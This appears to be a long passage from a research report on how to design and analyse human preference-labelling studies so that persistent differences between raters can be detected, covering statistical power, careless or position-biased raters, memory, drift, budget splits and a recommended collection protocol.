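A difference held by a small group adds little to persistent disagreement, even if the group feels strongly. The reason lies in how Saravanan and colleagues define τ, as a variance between raters. Suppose a share *w* of raters have an average label that differs by *g* from everyone else's. The overall average lies (1 − *w*)*g* from the group's average and *wg* from the others'. Weighting the squared distances by the two shares gives

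τ = w(1 − w)²g² + (1 − w)w²g² = w(1 − w)g²

τ is 0.25*g*² for an even split and 0.0475*g*² for a 5% minority, which is 5.3 times smaller. When the labels split evenly overall, the number of repeated pairs a test needs grows with 1/τ², so detecting the 5% minority takes about 28 times as many pairs.

The figures below are for *g* = 0.8, a difference of 40 percentage points in how often the two groups choose a response. The last column shows how many raters are needed if the dataset records who belongs to the group, each rater gives one label, and the analyst compares the two groups' averages with a two-sided test.

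| Group's share | τ | Repeated pairs, group unknown | Raters, group recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 241 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 590 | 80 |
| 10% | 0.058 | 1,860 | 140 |
| 5% | 0.030 | 6,690 | 260 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 154,000 | 1,240 |

Recording the right trait greatly reduces the number of raters needed, because that number then grows with 1/τ instead of 1/τ². But it requires guessing the trait in advance, while repeats can detect a group nobody thought to ask about.

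If the developer can recruit by the trait, oversampling makes a small group easier to detect. If half the recruits come from the 5% group, τ in the sample is 0.16, and 241 repeated pairs are enough instead of 6,690. A positive result is still valid for the population, because both groups exist there, but the disagreement is larger in the sample than in the population.

Reweighting corrects this by giving each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for the minority and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for everyone else. Suppose the minority's average label is −0.76 and the others' is 0.04. The unweighted average is −0.36, but the weighted average is zero, the true population value. Applying the same weights to the products of repeated labels brings τ back to 0.030.

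The correction makes population averages less precise because it weights some raters more heavily than others. If half the sample comes from the minority, 1,000 raters estimate the overall average about as precisely as 550 random ones. If only 20% does, they match about 880 random raters, and the number of pairs required still falls to 590. This milder oversampling is probably the better choice for a dataset that will also train a reward model.

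Oversampling people with a particular trait works only if that trait is correlated with the difference in preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that their two value dimensions explained little of the variation between countries, so adding countries would have done little to increase disagreement along those dimensions.

Some groups are also hard to recruit. Only about 50 of Community Alignment's 1,192 raters in India were 55 or older. Raters over 55 often struggled with the labelling tool and needed help by video call. All raters had to know some English, which may have excluded less-educated people in some countries. The team ran a second recruitment round aimed at underrepresented groups, then built balanced subsets that together keep 2,215 of the 3,603 raters. An analyst could instead reweight and use everyone's labels.

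Screening raters for agreement with the researchers has the opposite effect to oversampling. Suppose 20% of applicants have minority tastes and agree with the researchers 60% of the time, while the rest agree 75% of the time. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 34 of 50 test comparisons, about 16% of the minority and 90% of the majority pass. The minority's share falls from 20% to 4%, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many repeated pairs. Checks that don't depend on taste avoid this, such as the tests in Community Alignment where only one response was relevant to the prompt.

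### Strength ratings and rankings

Developers can also collect more information with each label. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the argument that binary labels may not be enough when groups differ. Linked binary labels can already reveal persistent differences, so the main reason to use richer formats for detection is efficiency.

A binary choice doesn't show how strongly a rater prefers a response, which makes hidden context harder to detect. Suppose preference strengths follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and two ratings of the same comparison by one rater have a correlation of 0.25. If the interface records only which response the rater preferred, the correlation falls to (2/π) × arcsin(0.25), or 0.16, and detection takes about 240 repeated pairs instead of 99. A four-point scale, with "much better" and "slightly better" on each side, reduces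 this to about 130.

Ratings create a new problem because people use scales differently. Suppose everyone prefers response A, but half the raters always call it slightly better (+1) and half always call it much better (+3). The variance between raters is 1, even though they all made the same choice. The analyst should therefore test the direction of choices separately, or first adjust for how each rater uses the scale.

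Kaufmann and colleagues handle such differences by comparing preference strength only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater. They note that explicit ratings take extra effort and that people may find it hard to judge the strength of their own preferences. Their method can instead use response times, since quick choices often indicate strong preferences. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. The simulations tested reward modelling and linked response times to preference strength by design, so the saving for detection in real data could be smaller. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses response times, to supply information about average benefit that binary choices lack when raters differ. It models a rater as gathering evidence about the two responses until waiting longer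 is no longer worthwhile.

Strength ratings can also help a developer decide which comparisons to repeat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons as diverging, but raters strongly preferred opposite responses on only 11% and 15%. Repeating these strongly divided comparisons seems more likely to reveal stable differences than repeating those where most raters had only a slight preference.

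Rankings provide more information than choices for the same amount of reading. Choosing a favorite from four responses has four possible outcomes, as does choosing the better response in each of two pairs, while ranking all four has 24. Raters may not need to rank all four, since Zhao and Xia show that under the Plackett–Luce model, naming the best and second-best is enough to identify two types. But a ranking records only one occasion, so if a rater's mood affects the whole ranking, only a second ranking on another day can separate that mood from a lasting preference.

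## Carelessness, order effects and other causes of false detections

A significant test result shows that raters differ persistently, but it doesn't show that they want different things. Some raters may pay less attention than others, habitually click the response on the left, or remember what they chose last time. These all count as hidden context, but a developer who mistakes them for differences in values could personalize a chatbot for people who were clicking at random.

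### Raters who choose at random

Suppose everyone who reads responses A and B carefully tends to prefer A. Half the raters read carefully and choose A 90% of the time, and the other half choose at random. A careful rater contradicts their own earlier label 18% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, so the average is 34%. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time. Doubling the 8-point gap between these rates gives τ = 0.16, and dividing by the total variance of the labels, 0.84, gives ρ = 0.19. By the formula for repeats, about 170 raters who each label the comparison twice would be enough to detect this difference, even though nobody prefers B.

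Pairs of labels can't reveal the mistake, because a population with a real minority preference can produce exactly the same pairs:

| Population | Both labels A | Both labels B | One of each | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half choose A with probability 0.9, half at random | 53% | 13% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 80% choose A with probability 0.8, 20% with probability 0.3 | 53% | 13% | 34% | 0.16 |

To tell these cases apart, the developer has to check whether any group reliably chooses the less popular response. Suppose 200 raters each label 20 comparisons of this kind. The developer uses the first ten labels to select raters who chose the less popular response at least six times, then checks those raters' other ten labels. About 35 to 38 raters are selected in either population. On the other ten labels, they choose the less popular response 50% of the time in the first population, where they were only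 guessing, and 69% of the time in the second. Random clicking can't push this share reliably above half, however many raters are careless.

Even a group that reliably chooses the less popular response may not have different values. Some raters may have misread which button means what. Others may not know enough to spot a mistake, and so prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. Adding a few comparisons with a verified right answer would expose both problems.

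Careless answers can create false patterns in questionnaire data. For *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) gave 386 people online a set of psychiatric questionnaires that included a few questions with impossible or very unlikely answers. Of these participants, 22% gave at least one such answer. Most people have few symptoms, so someone who ticks boxes at random looks ill. Removing the careless participants reduced the share of the sample that met the threshold for hypomania from 13% to 4%. Careless participants may also do badly on other tasks, which makes symptoms appear to predict poor performance. The risk of this false finding grows with the sample size. Preference data has the same problem when most people prefer one of the two answers, because random choices look like dissent.

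The screening method matters too. Checking accuracy on a decision-making task flagged only 7% of the same participants.

Careless answers can also distort comparisons between demographic groups. Suppose 2% of people belong to some group, and 10% of raters pick at random from the form's five options. Honest members then make up 1.8% of all raters and careless raters who picked that group make up 2%, so more than half of the apparent group answered at random.

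*Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* points out that people who answer carelessly can't produce truly random sequences and sometimes answer in patterns such as 1-2-3-4-5. These patterns can create stronger false signals than random answers. *More than just noise* cites simulations in which 10% of respondents answering reverse-worded questions carelessly was enough to produce spurious factors, which an analyst might mistake for real traits.

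Repeated comparisons can help identify careless raters. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend them over checks by an expert, who may mistake a difference in taste for an error. They also calculate that on three of four datasets, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater, because most comparisons are close calls.

Removing raters who contradict themselves and then testing for heterogeneity on the same repeated questions can produce a false detection. Suppose 240 raters answer the same question twice by tossing a coin. About 120 will give the same answer both times by chance. Keeping only those raters leaves about 60 who chose A twice and 60 who chose B twice, which looks like a completely divided population. Screening therefore has to use different questions from the ones used in the test.

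### Contradictions on similar prompts

If all raters waver equally, real differences between them become harder to detect. Wavering causes false detections mainly when some raters waver more than others, as in the example above.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used text similarity to find cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistent cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Their paper, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, has also circulated as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

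Much of the apparent inconsistency in PRISM ratings disappears when only identical texts are compared. Of the 136 inconsistent cases, 135 involved the same prompt, but only 65 involved the same response. A later check on about 44,000 PRISM pairs found score gaps of at least 15 points in 55% of them. That set is so large that it probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which raters were supposed to score differently. The median rate of 56% per rater probably comes from this larger set too, so it isn't good evidence that raters are unstable.

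In PluriHarms, no two prompts were identical. The researchers themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about 14- to 16-year-olds. A rater who scores these differently hasn't contradicted themselves. A second analysis allowed for this:

- On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 47 of 281 observations (17%) differed by more than 30 points.
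- On the other four, 31 of 392 (8%) differed by more than 15 points in the unexpected direction.

Together these make 12%, which is a better estimate of inconsistency than 36%. Even 12% may be too high, because raters as a group evidently saw a difference between the two versions in one of the "equivalent" pairs. Both versions were requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but raters gave them average scores of 80 and 65.

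The objection doesn't explain the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. One rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as ratings with no real preference behind them, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as errors in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They argue that inattention is an unlikely explanation because the type of inconsistency depended on the content. But they used the content to decide the type, so their method of classification partly produces this pattern.

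They also report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but that figure seems to combine two results. The researchers ranked raters by inconsistency, split them at the median and simulated panels of five. Using only the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. A random split would change some labels too, about six if the share of raters who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts.

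The ranking also measured inconsistency differently, by how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts. Someone who gives 20 to a mild prompt and 95 to a graphic one on the same theme counts as inconsistent, even though the gap may come from reading both carefully. The less consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so removing them might remove people with more permissive values.

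### The left-hand response

A rater who always clicks the response on the left can appear to have a strong preference. Suppose 10% of raters do this and the rest toss coins, and each rater first sees the two responses in random order. The result depends on the order at the second showing:

| Order at the second showing | Labels that match | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 55% | 0.10 |
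| Random | 50% | 0 |
| Always reversed | 45% | −0.10 |

Reversing every repeat overcorrects and could cancel out a real difference between raters. Reversing exactly half is better, because the average of the estimates from the reversed and unreversed repeats is correct, and half the difference between them measures the habit of clicking the same position. Random order makes habitual clickers look like random choosers but leaves them in the data, so it is still necessary to check for a group that reliably chooses the less popular response.

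People seem to have only a weak habit of favoring a response because of its position. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbots in several languages, duplicated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that its raters favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points, but couldn't determine whether this was habit or whether stronger models had more often supplied the second response. Assigning positions at random would have distinguished between these explanations.

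Individual raters may favor one position even when the overall split is even. In data with random positions, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 60% of the time. Half the people could still favor the left and half the right. An analyst with rater identifiers can check for this by treating position as another feature and testing whether raters' shares of left-hand choices vary more than chance would produce.

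### Remembering the first answer

Memory makes raters look more consistent than they are. If raters copy a remembered answer on 16% of repeats and choose at random otherwise, their labels match 58% of the time. This gives ρ = 0.16, the same as for two opposed types of rater, one choosing a given response 70% of the time and the other 30%.

The usual remedy is to put time and other work between the two showings of an item. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items, and a different session if possible. There is little evidence on how long a gap is enough, partly because researchers rarely ask the same person about the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report doing so.

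*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters repeat ratings after a long delay, with the order reversed. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Different raters agreed much less, with a score of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters may have applied stable but different standards, although staying within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale.

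A developer could also measure memory directly by repeating some comparisons between two responses that differ by a single synonym. Hardly anyone would have a real preference, so if the order of the responses is random, any agreement above 50% between the two labels is mostly due to memory. This method will underestimate the effect of memory if people remember striking comparisons better than dull ones. Using different comparisons avoids the problem, but then the analyst needs a feature that connects them.

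### Drift

Raters get tired, learn and change their standards. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Two of them had their longest runs in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

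A mood that lasts through a session inflates ρ, while changes in a rater between a label and its repeat lower it. Drift can also make raters look different even when they all change in the same way. Suppose everyone chooses the long response 60% of the time in January and 40% in June. If half the raters worked only in January and half only in June, they would look like two types with δ = 0.2.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how to look for drift in a rater's labels. Two people labelled phrases from research papers, marking some as annoying, and each person's work included 80 hidden repeats. One person kept the same label on 67 of the repeats, but their share of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, while staying flat within each batch. The phrases appeared in random order, so the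 rise affected all kinds of phrase alike. A preference study can get the same protection by randomizing the order of comparisons and having every rater work throughout the collection period.

Raters can also change together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. The texts seem to have been chosen partly by how far apart the first scores were. Large disagreements tend to shrink on a second reading even if the raters haven't changed, so this selection may explain some of the increase in agreement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which people label the same texts before and after their main work.

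### Instructions, interfaces and vague prompts

If a company rewrites its instructions halfway through a project, raters who worked before the change and raters who worked after it may look like two types. Screen layout can have a similar effect. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that labels depended on how researchers arranged the questions, such as whether all questions about an item appeared on one screen. These changes can also hide real differences between raters, because a change between a label and its repeat makes raters look less consistent. Recording the version of the instructions and layout with every label lets an analyst compare only raters who used the same one. Randomly assigning versions also lets the analyst measure their effect.

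Raters may also read the same instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean supportive. Both would pass every consistency check, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Repeats would correctly show that these raters differ, but the remedy might be a clearer question instead of a personalized chatbot. To test whether the wording is the cause, a developer can interview some raters or randomly give half of them a more specific question.

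Some disagreements between raters come from the comparison itself. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) sorts disagreements into ten causes under four headings: vague prompts, response style, refusals and errors. One disagreement can have several causes. Errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements examined and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, and some of those raters may have missed the error. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and those disagreements look more like differences in taste. Where the prompt was vague, rewriting it to state what the user wanted and collecting new labels would show how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

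### Raters who choose their prompts

Skipping comparisons, like writing one's own prompts, can make differences in topic look like differences in taste. Someone who skips everything except coding questions may choose long responses more often than someone who skips coding questions, even if their tastes are identical. Both practices usually make raters look more different than they are, and assigning comparisons at random without allowing skips prevents both problems. If skipping is necessary, the developer should record it and compare raters only on comparisons that both of them labelled.

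### Shuffling raters within comparisons

A permutation test compares like with like in this way. For each comparison, the analyst keeps the labels but randomly shuffles which of its raters gave which label. This preserves how lopsided each comparison is and which comparisons each rater labelled, and breaks only the link between a rater's labels on different comparisons. The analyst repeats the shuffle thousands of times, each time recalculating a measure of how much raters differ, such as the variance of their totals. The result is significant at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the shuffles produce a value at least as large as the one from the real data.

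Suppose four raters label the same three comparisons between a long and a short response, and the same two raters choose the long one every time while the other two choose the short one. There are six ways to split four raters like this, so if the split were random on each comparison, the chance that the second and third both match the first would be 1/36, or 2.8%. Three comparisons are just enough for a significant result here, since with two the chance would be 1/6.

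The test remains valid when raters choose their own comparisons, as long as several raters label each one and labels are shuffled only within a comparison. If all raters have the same tastes, each label on a comparison is equally likely to have come from any of the raters who labelled it. If labels were shuffled across comparisons, a coder and a poet with the same tastes could look like opposed types because they chose different comparisons.

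The test works on MultiPref but is useless for most of PRISM, where a single rater per comparison leaves nothing to shuffle.

The test is invalid when raters are not interchangeable despite having identical tastes. If they used different versions of the instructions, the analyst should shuffle labels only among raters who used the same version. If moods affect whole sessions, shuffling single labels separates those given in the same mood, which makes the real data look unusually consistent by comparison. The analyst can instead swap whole sessions between raters who labelled the same batch. If a project dismissed raters for disagreeing with others, which labels remain depends on who gave them. Shuffling can't undo that selection, so the analyst also needs the dismissed raters' labels.

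Shuffling doesn't remove the problem of carelessness. Careful raters and raters who answer at random really do differ, so a valid test should detect that difference. The developer still has to check whether anyone reliably chooses the less popular response.

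## Experiments on dividing a labelling budget between raters and items

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could collect one label on each of 3,000 items or ten on each of 300. An item is whatever raters judge, such as a comment, a translation or a comparison between two responses. The results of published experiments conflict on which option is better. Nearly all the experiments on AI data measure how reliably a dataset shows which of two AI systems is better, and none measures the power to detect differences between raters.

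### Ranking systems by their average score

When the goal is to rank systems, collecting one label per item on more items usually works best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this on machine translation. Three professional translators, from a pool of seven for English–German and six for English–Chinese, rated each translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study confirmed the direction of every significant difference in the first. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

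A second label on the same item reduces only the noise from raters, whereas a label on a new item also reduces the noise from the choice of items. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, for a fixed labelling budget, one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 300 items, the better one is right on 60% of them, and each label is correct 80% of the time. With one label per item, a one-sided test has about 67% power to identify the better classifier. If the same 300 labels are instead divided among 100 items, three to each, the majority label is correct 90% of the time, but power falls to about 48%.

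The total number of raters still matters. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), 60 crowd workers per task judged summaries of 100 news articles, with three workers per summary. Steen and Markert fitted a statistical model to the scores and used it to simulate other designs. With 100 articles and three judgements per summary, power dropped sharply when only a few people made all the judgements. For the same total number of judgements, designs with one judgement per summary had more power than those with three. A developer can apply both findings by giving each item to one rater and recruiting many raters.

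Using too few raters can also produce false positives. When three simulated raters judged everything, an ordinary t-test found a difference between equally good systems in about 40% of simulations. This happened because each rater preferred particular systems, and the preferences of three people often don't cancel out. Such preferences interfere with ranking systems, but they are what a test for hidden context is meant to detect. The mixed-effects model that Steen and Markert recommend allows each rater to favour different systems, so a developer could also use it to estimate how much raters differ.

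The translation result applies more narrowly, because Riley and colleagues used expert raters and compared only one and two ratings per item. They also acknowledge that a stable ranking can still be biased. A study that always used the same rater could produce a very stable ranking even if that rater had unusual tastes.

### Matching the spread of opinion

The advice changes when a system has to match the range of human answers, not just the most common one. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels. For each simulated item, one of two systems drew its answers from the same distribution as the human answers, and the other drew from a distorted version of it. The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

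They tried several ways of scoring the systems. Accuracy checks whether a system's most common answer matches the majority's. Total variation compares the shares of people and system responses that gave each answer. The results below show the smallest total that reached statistical significance, and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value at that total:

| Dataset | Labels, accuracy | Raters per item | Labels, total variation | Raters per item |
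|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code, offensive content in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, first question about tweets | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, third question about tweets | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. It adds that extra items help more than extra raters when the goal is to match the majority vote.

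The large numbers of raters per item leave room for very few items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments, and the last row of the table describes a study of a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the worse system's answers are distorted on every item. Real systems usually have different strengths, so eight items could easily favour the one that is worse overall. One to eight raters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals, even for total variation. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their recommendations by collecting new data.

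Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used similar simulations for numerical ratings. They found that five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common measures. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in average error took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels. When they counted the items on which each system came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters, because extra raters shift the averages slightly but rarely change which system is closer.

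The gap between 1,000 and 25,000 labels is partly due to how different the researchers made the two systems and which measure they used. A developer therefore can't use either total without knowing how large a difference to expect.

Labelling more items can also be better than adding raters per item when the goal is to learn about opinion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each additional vote improves predictions of a panel's votes in three datasets about emotion. The second additional vote on an item reduced prediction error by about a third as much as the first. In all 15 settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

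### Tracking raters across items

These simulations of raters per item treat each label as if it came from a different person. In practice, a strict rater may mark many conversations as unsafe, so that rater's labels are not independent. Suppose 40 raters each judge the same 25 conversations, and differences in strictness account for 10% of the variance of a single label. They add 0.1/40, or 0.0025, to the variance of the overall average. An analyst who treated the 1,000 labels as coming from 1,000 people would calculate that they add only 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001.

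*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake by resampling real labels. One method drew raters separately for each item, which broke the link between a person's labels. Another drew each rater once and kept that person's labels on all the sampled items. On DICES, where every rater judged every conversation, keeping each rater's labels together raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure of error. The best number may be higher, because 100 was the most the researchers tried.

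Raters of the Toxicity dataset worked in batches of 20 comments. Keeping track of raters and batches raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight measures and from 500 to 1,000 for three others. The researchers tested only a few label totals, so the true increases could be quite different. For one measure, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20, but each comment had only about five real raters. The simulation reached 20 by drawing the same people repeatedly, so it can't show how 20 different people would rate a comment.

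The DICES results are also indirect evidence that its raters differ persistently. Keeping the links between each rater's labels gave higher p-values than breaking them on all seven measures that reached significance both ways. If raters were interchangeable, breaking the links should have made little difference. The results don't show whether the raters differ in values, strictness or attention.

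### Which advice applies to detecting rater differences?

The studies disagree mainly because they ask different questions. To see how the question changes the best design, suppose a developer has 2,400 labels on comparisons between responses from two models. Two people's labels on the same comparison have a correlation of 0.2, because some responses are better than others. One person's labels on different comparisons have a correlation of 0.04, because some people prefer the first model's style. The detection limits below come from the same approximations as those for MultiPref and PRISM, and assume that the developer records rater identifiers and assigns comparisons at random:

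| Design | Margin of error for a model's overall win rate | Margin for the split on one comparison | Smallest detectable δ, known direction | Smallest detectable δ, unknown direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 raters, 1 label each, 2,400 comparisons | ±2.0 points | Can't estimate | None | None |
| 120 raters, 20 labels each, 2,400 comparisons | ±2.7 points | Can't estimate | 0.13 | None |
| 120 raters, 20 labels each, 240 comparisons | ±3.8 points | ±31 points | 0.13 | About 0.3 to 0.4 |

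The second design follows the advice to collect one label per item, but it can still detect raters who consistently favour one model. Its margin of error for the win rate is only about a third wider than with 2,400 separate raters. Ten raters per comparison help when the developer doesn't know what divides people, but they still give a poor estimate of opinion on any one comparison.

The advice to use many raters per item applies only partly to detecting hidden context, because having several raters label the same item doesn't by itself show whether they differ persistently. Detecting stable disagreements specific to one comparison still requires the same raters to label it more than once, and none of these experiments tested how many repeats to collect.

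The warning about small rater pools does apply here. If 20% of people belong to a minority type, seven randomly chosen raters have a 21% chance of including nobody of that type. Collecting more labels from the same seven raters does not reduce that chance.

### Too few comparisons

Psychologists face a related problem when they show a sample of pictures or words to a sample of people. If everyone sees the same few pictures, adding people eventually stops increasing the statistical power for conclusions about pictures in general.

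The same thing happens if a developer asks whether people generally prefer longer responses and gives every rater the same ten comparisons. Suppose people choose the longer response 60% of the time overall, so the average label is 0.2. The averages for individual comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.4, because the shorter response is sometimes better. Unlimited raters would give the developer exact averages for only those ten comparisons, so power couldn't rise above about 29% in a standard two-sided test. Reaching 80% would take about 34 comparisons, even with unlimited raters.

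This limit doesn't apply if the developer only wants to know whether raters differ on those ten comparisons, because repeated labels from enough raters can detect any real difference on them. It does apply if the developer wants to know whether raters differ on prompts in general. If one comparison in 20 persistently divides people, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no divisive comparisons. With a hundred comparisons, that chance falls below 1%. Different groups of raters can label different sets of comparisons, so covering more of them need not mean more work for each person.

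### Repeated choices in economics

Economists have studied differences between people more directly, using surveys in which each person makes several choices. They often analyse these with a mixed logit model, which extends the kind of formula used in Bradley–Terry by giving each person their own weights on features such as cost.

In *A Monte Carlo analysis to explore the effect of data richness*, Cherchi and Ortúzar simulated travellers choosing between two options with different travel times and costs. The travellers differed in how much they minded a longer journey. The last column below shows the estimated spread of these tastes divided by its standard error, ignoring the sign. Values above about 2 are statistically significant.

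| People | Choices each | Total choices | Evidence that tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 10.9 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 11.9 |

In the simulation, two choices from each of 100 people revealed differences that single choices from 2,000 people did not. The second choice was almost a repeat of the first, since the cost stayed the same and the gap in travel time grew by only 5%. Each simulated choice had a new random error, whereas real people might remember their first answer.

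Going from two choices per rater to four made little difference when the total number of choices stayed the same, probably because the raters' simulated tastes varied so much. Walter and colleagues found that extra measurements per person help mainly when differences between people are small.

One choice per person could be enough to detect differences in taste when the gaps in travel time varied more, but the estimates were often inaccurate. In three of the four single-choice datasets with a significant result, the model overstated the spread of tastes by about 50% to 90% relative to the average taste. With two or more choices per person, the overstatement was at most 17% in the reported results. *Empirical Identification in the Mixed Logit Model* (Cherchi and Ortúzar, 2008), a later version of the study, also concludes that several choices per person make differences in taste easier to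 recover and sample size less important.

Differences between people are harder to measure when each person's tastes also change from one choice to the next. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, simulated 31 patterns of variation and fitted models more than 16,000 times. With large enough samples, every method they tried could detect differences between people. But when tastes also varied within each person, only the most computationally intensive method adequately captured both kinds of variation. *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity* proposes an alternative because the usual method becomes computationally demanding as samples grow.

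A developer testing for hidden context has an easier task, because the covariance between repeated labels measures persistent disagreement regardless of why a rater is inconsistent, as long as the inconsistency is independent from one label to the next.

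## A collection protocol for alignment teams

A developer who is about to collect preference labels can make most kinds of hidden context detectable at little cost. The most expensive step in the protocol below takes about a quarter of the labelling budget, and a lighter version of that step takes 8%.

| Step | Cost in labels | What it makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| Store a rater code, session, time, display order and instruction version with every label | None | Differences along a known feature, moods, a habit of clicking one side, effects of rewritten instructions |
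| Assign comparisons at random | None | Whether raters differ, separately from the topics they saw |
| Give all raters some comparisons from a shared pool | 8–25% of the budget | Differences along a direction nobody has named |
| Repeat a few pool comparisons in a later session | 2–5% of the budget | Persistent disagreement, including opinions specific to one comparison |
| Publish unmerged labels | None, but raters lose some privacy | All of these, by outside researchers |

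The labelling tool should store the context when the rater clicks, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Each rater's code is a random string, and the developer keeps the list matching codes to people in a separate file. Dates can matter even when the instructions never change. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) compare word-similarity ratings collected nearly 20 years apart. The pair "Arafat" and "peace" scored much higher in the original ratings than in the later ones.

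A program should choose which comparisons each rater sees. If some comparisons need a Hindi speaker or a programmer, the program can choose at random among the raters who qualify. A developer who wants natural prompts can let people write the prompts first and then assign those prompts at random to other raters.

The shared pool should include a random sample of ordinary comparisons, so the results apply to normal use. It can also include some with deliberately contrasting responses, as long as the developer records which ones they are. Raters should see pool comparisons mixed in with their other work.

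The repeats come from the pool because estimating persistent disagreement requires both overlap and repeats. Raters should see the repeated items again in another session, preferably days later, with the order of the two responses swapped half the time. Saravanan and colleagues intend their method for this kind of dataset, in which most labels are ordinary and a small "calibration subset" contains repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend small repeated subsets, in reply to the objection that repeats cost too much, but they leave open how much a developer needs to spend.

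In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) argue for the last step, urging developers to release each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, and to document how they recruited raters and assigned the work. In a dataset about emotions in text, they found that 27 of 82 raters had very low agreement (a kappa below 0.3) with the majority's labels for disgust. They acknowledge that some of those raters may have been careless, but a researcher who has only the merged labels can't check.

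### A budget of 20,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 200 raters who give 100 labels each. Each rater labels 70 comparisons that nobody else sees and 25 from the shared pool, then labels five of those 25 again. If a label takes two minutes and raters earn $15 an hour, each rater works for 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the labels cost $10,000. The pool accounts for $2,500 of that and the repeats for another $500.

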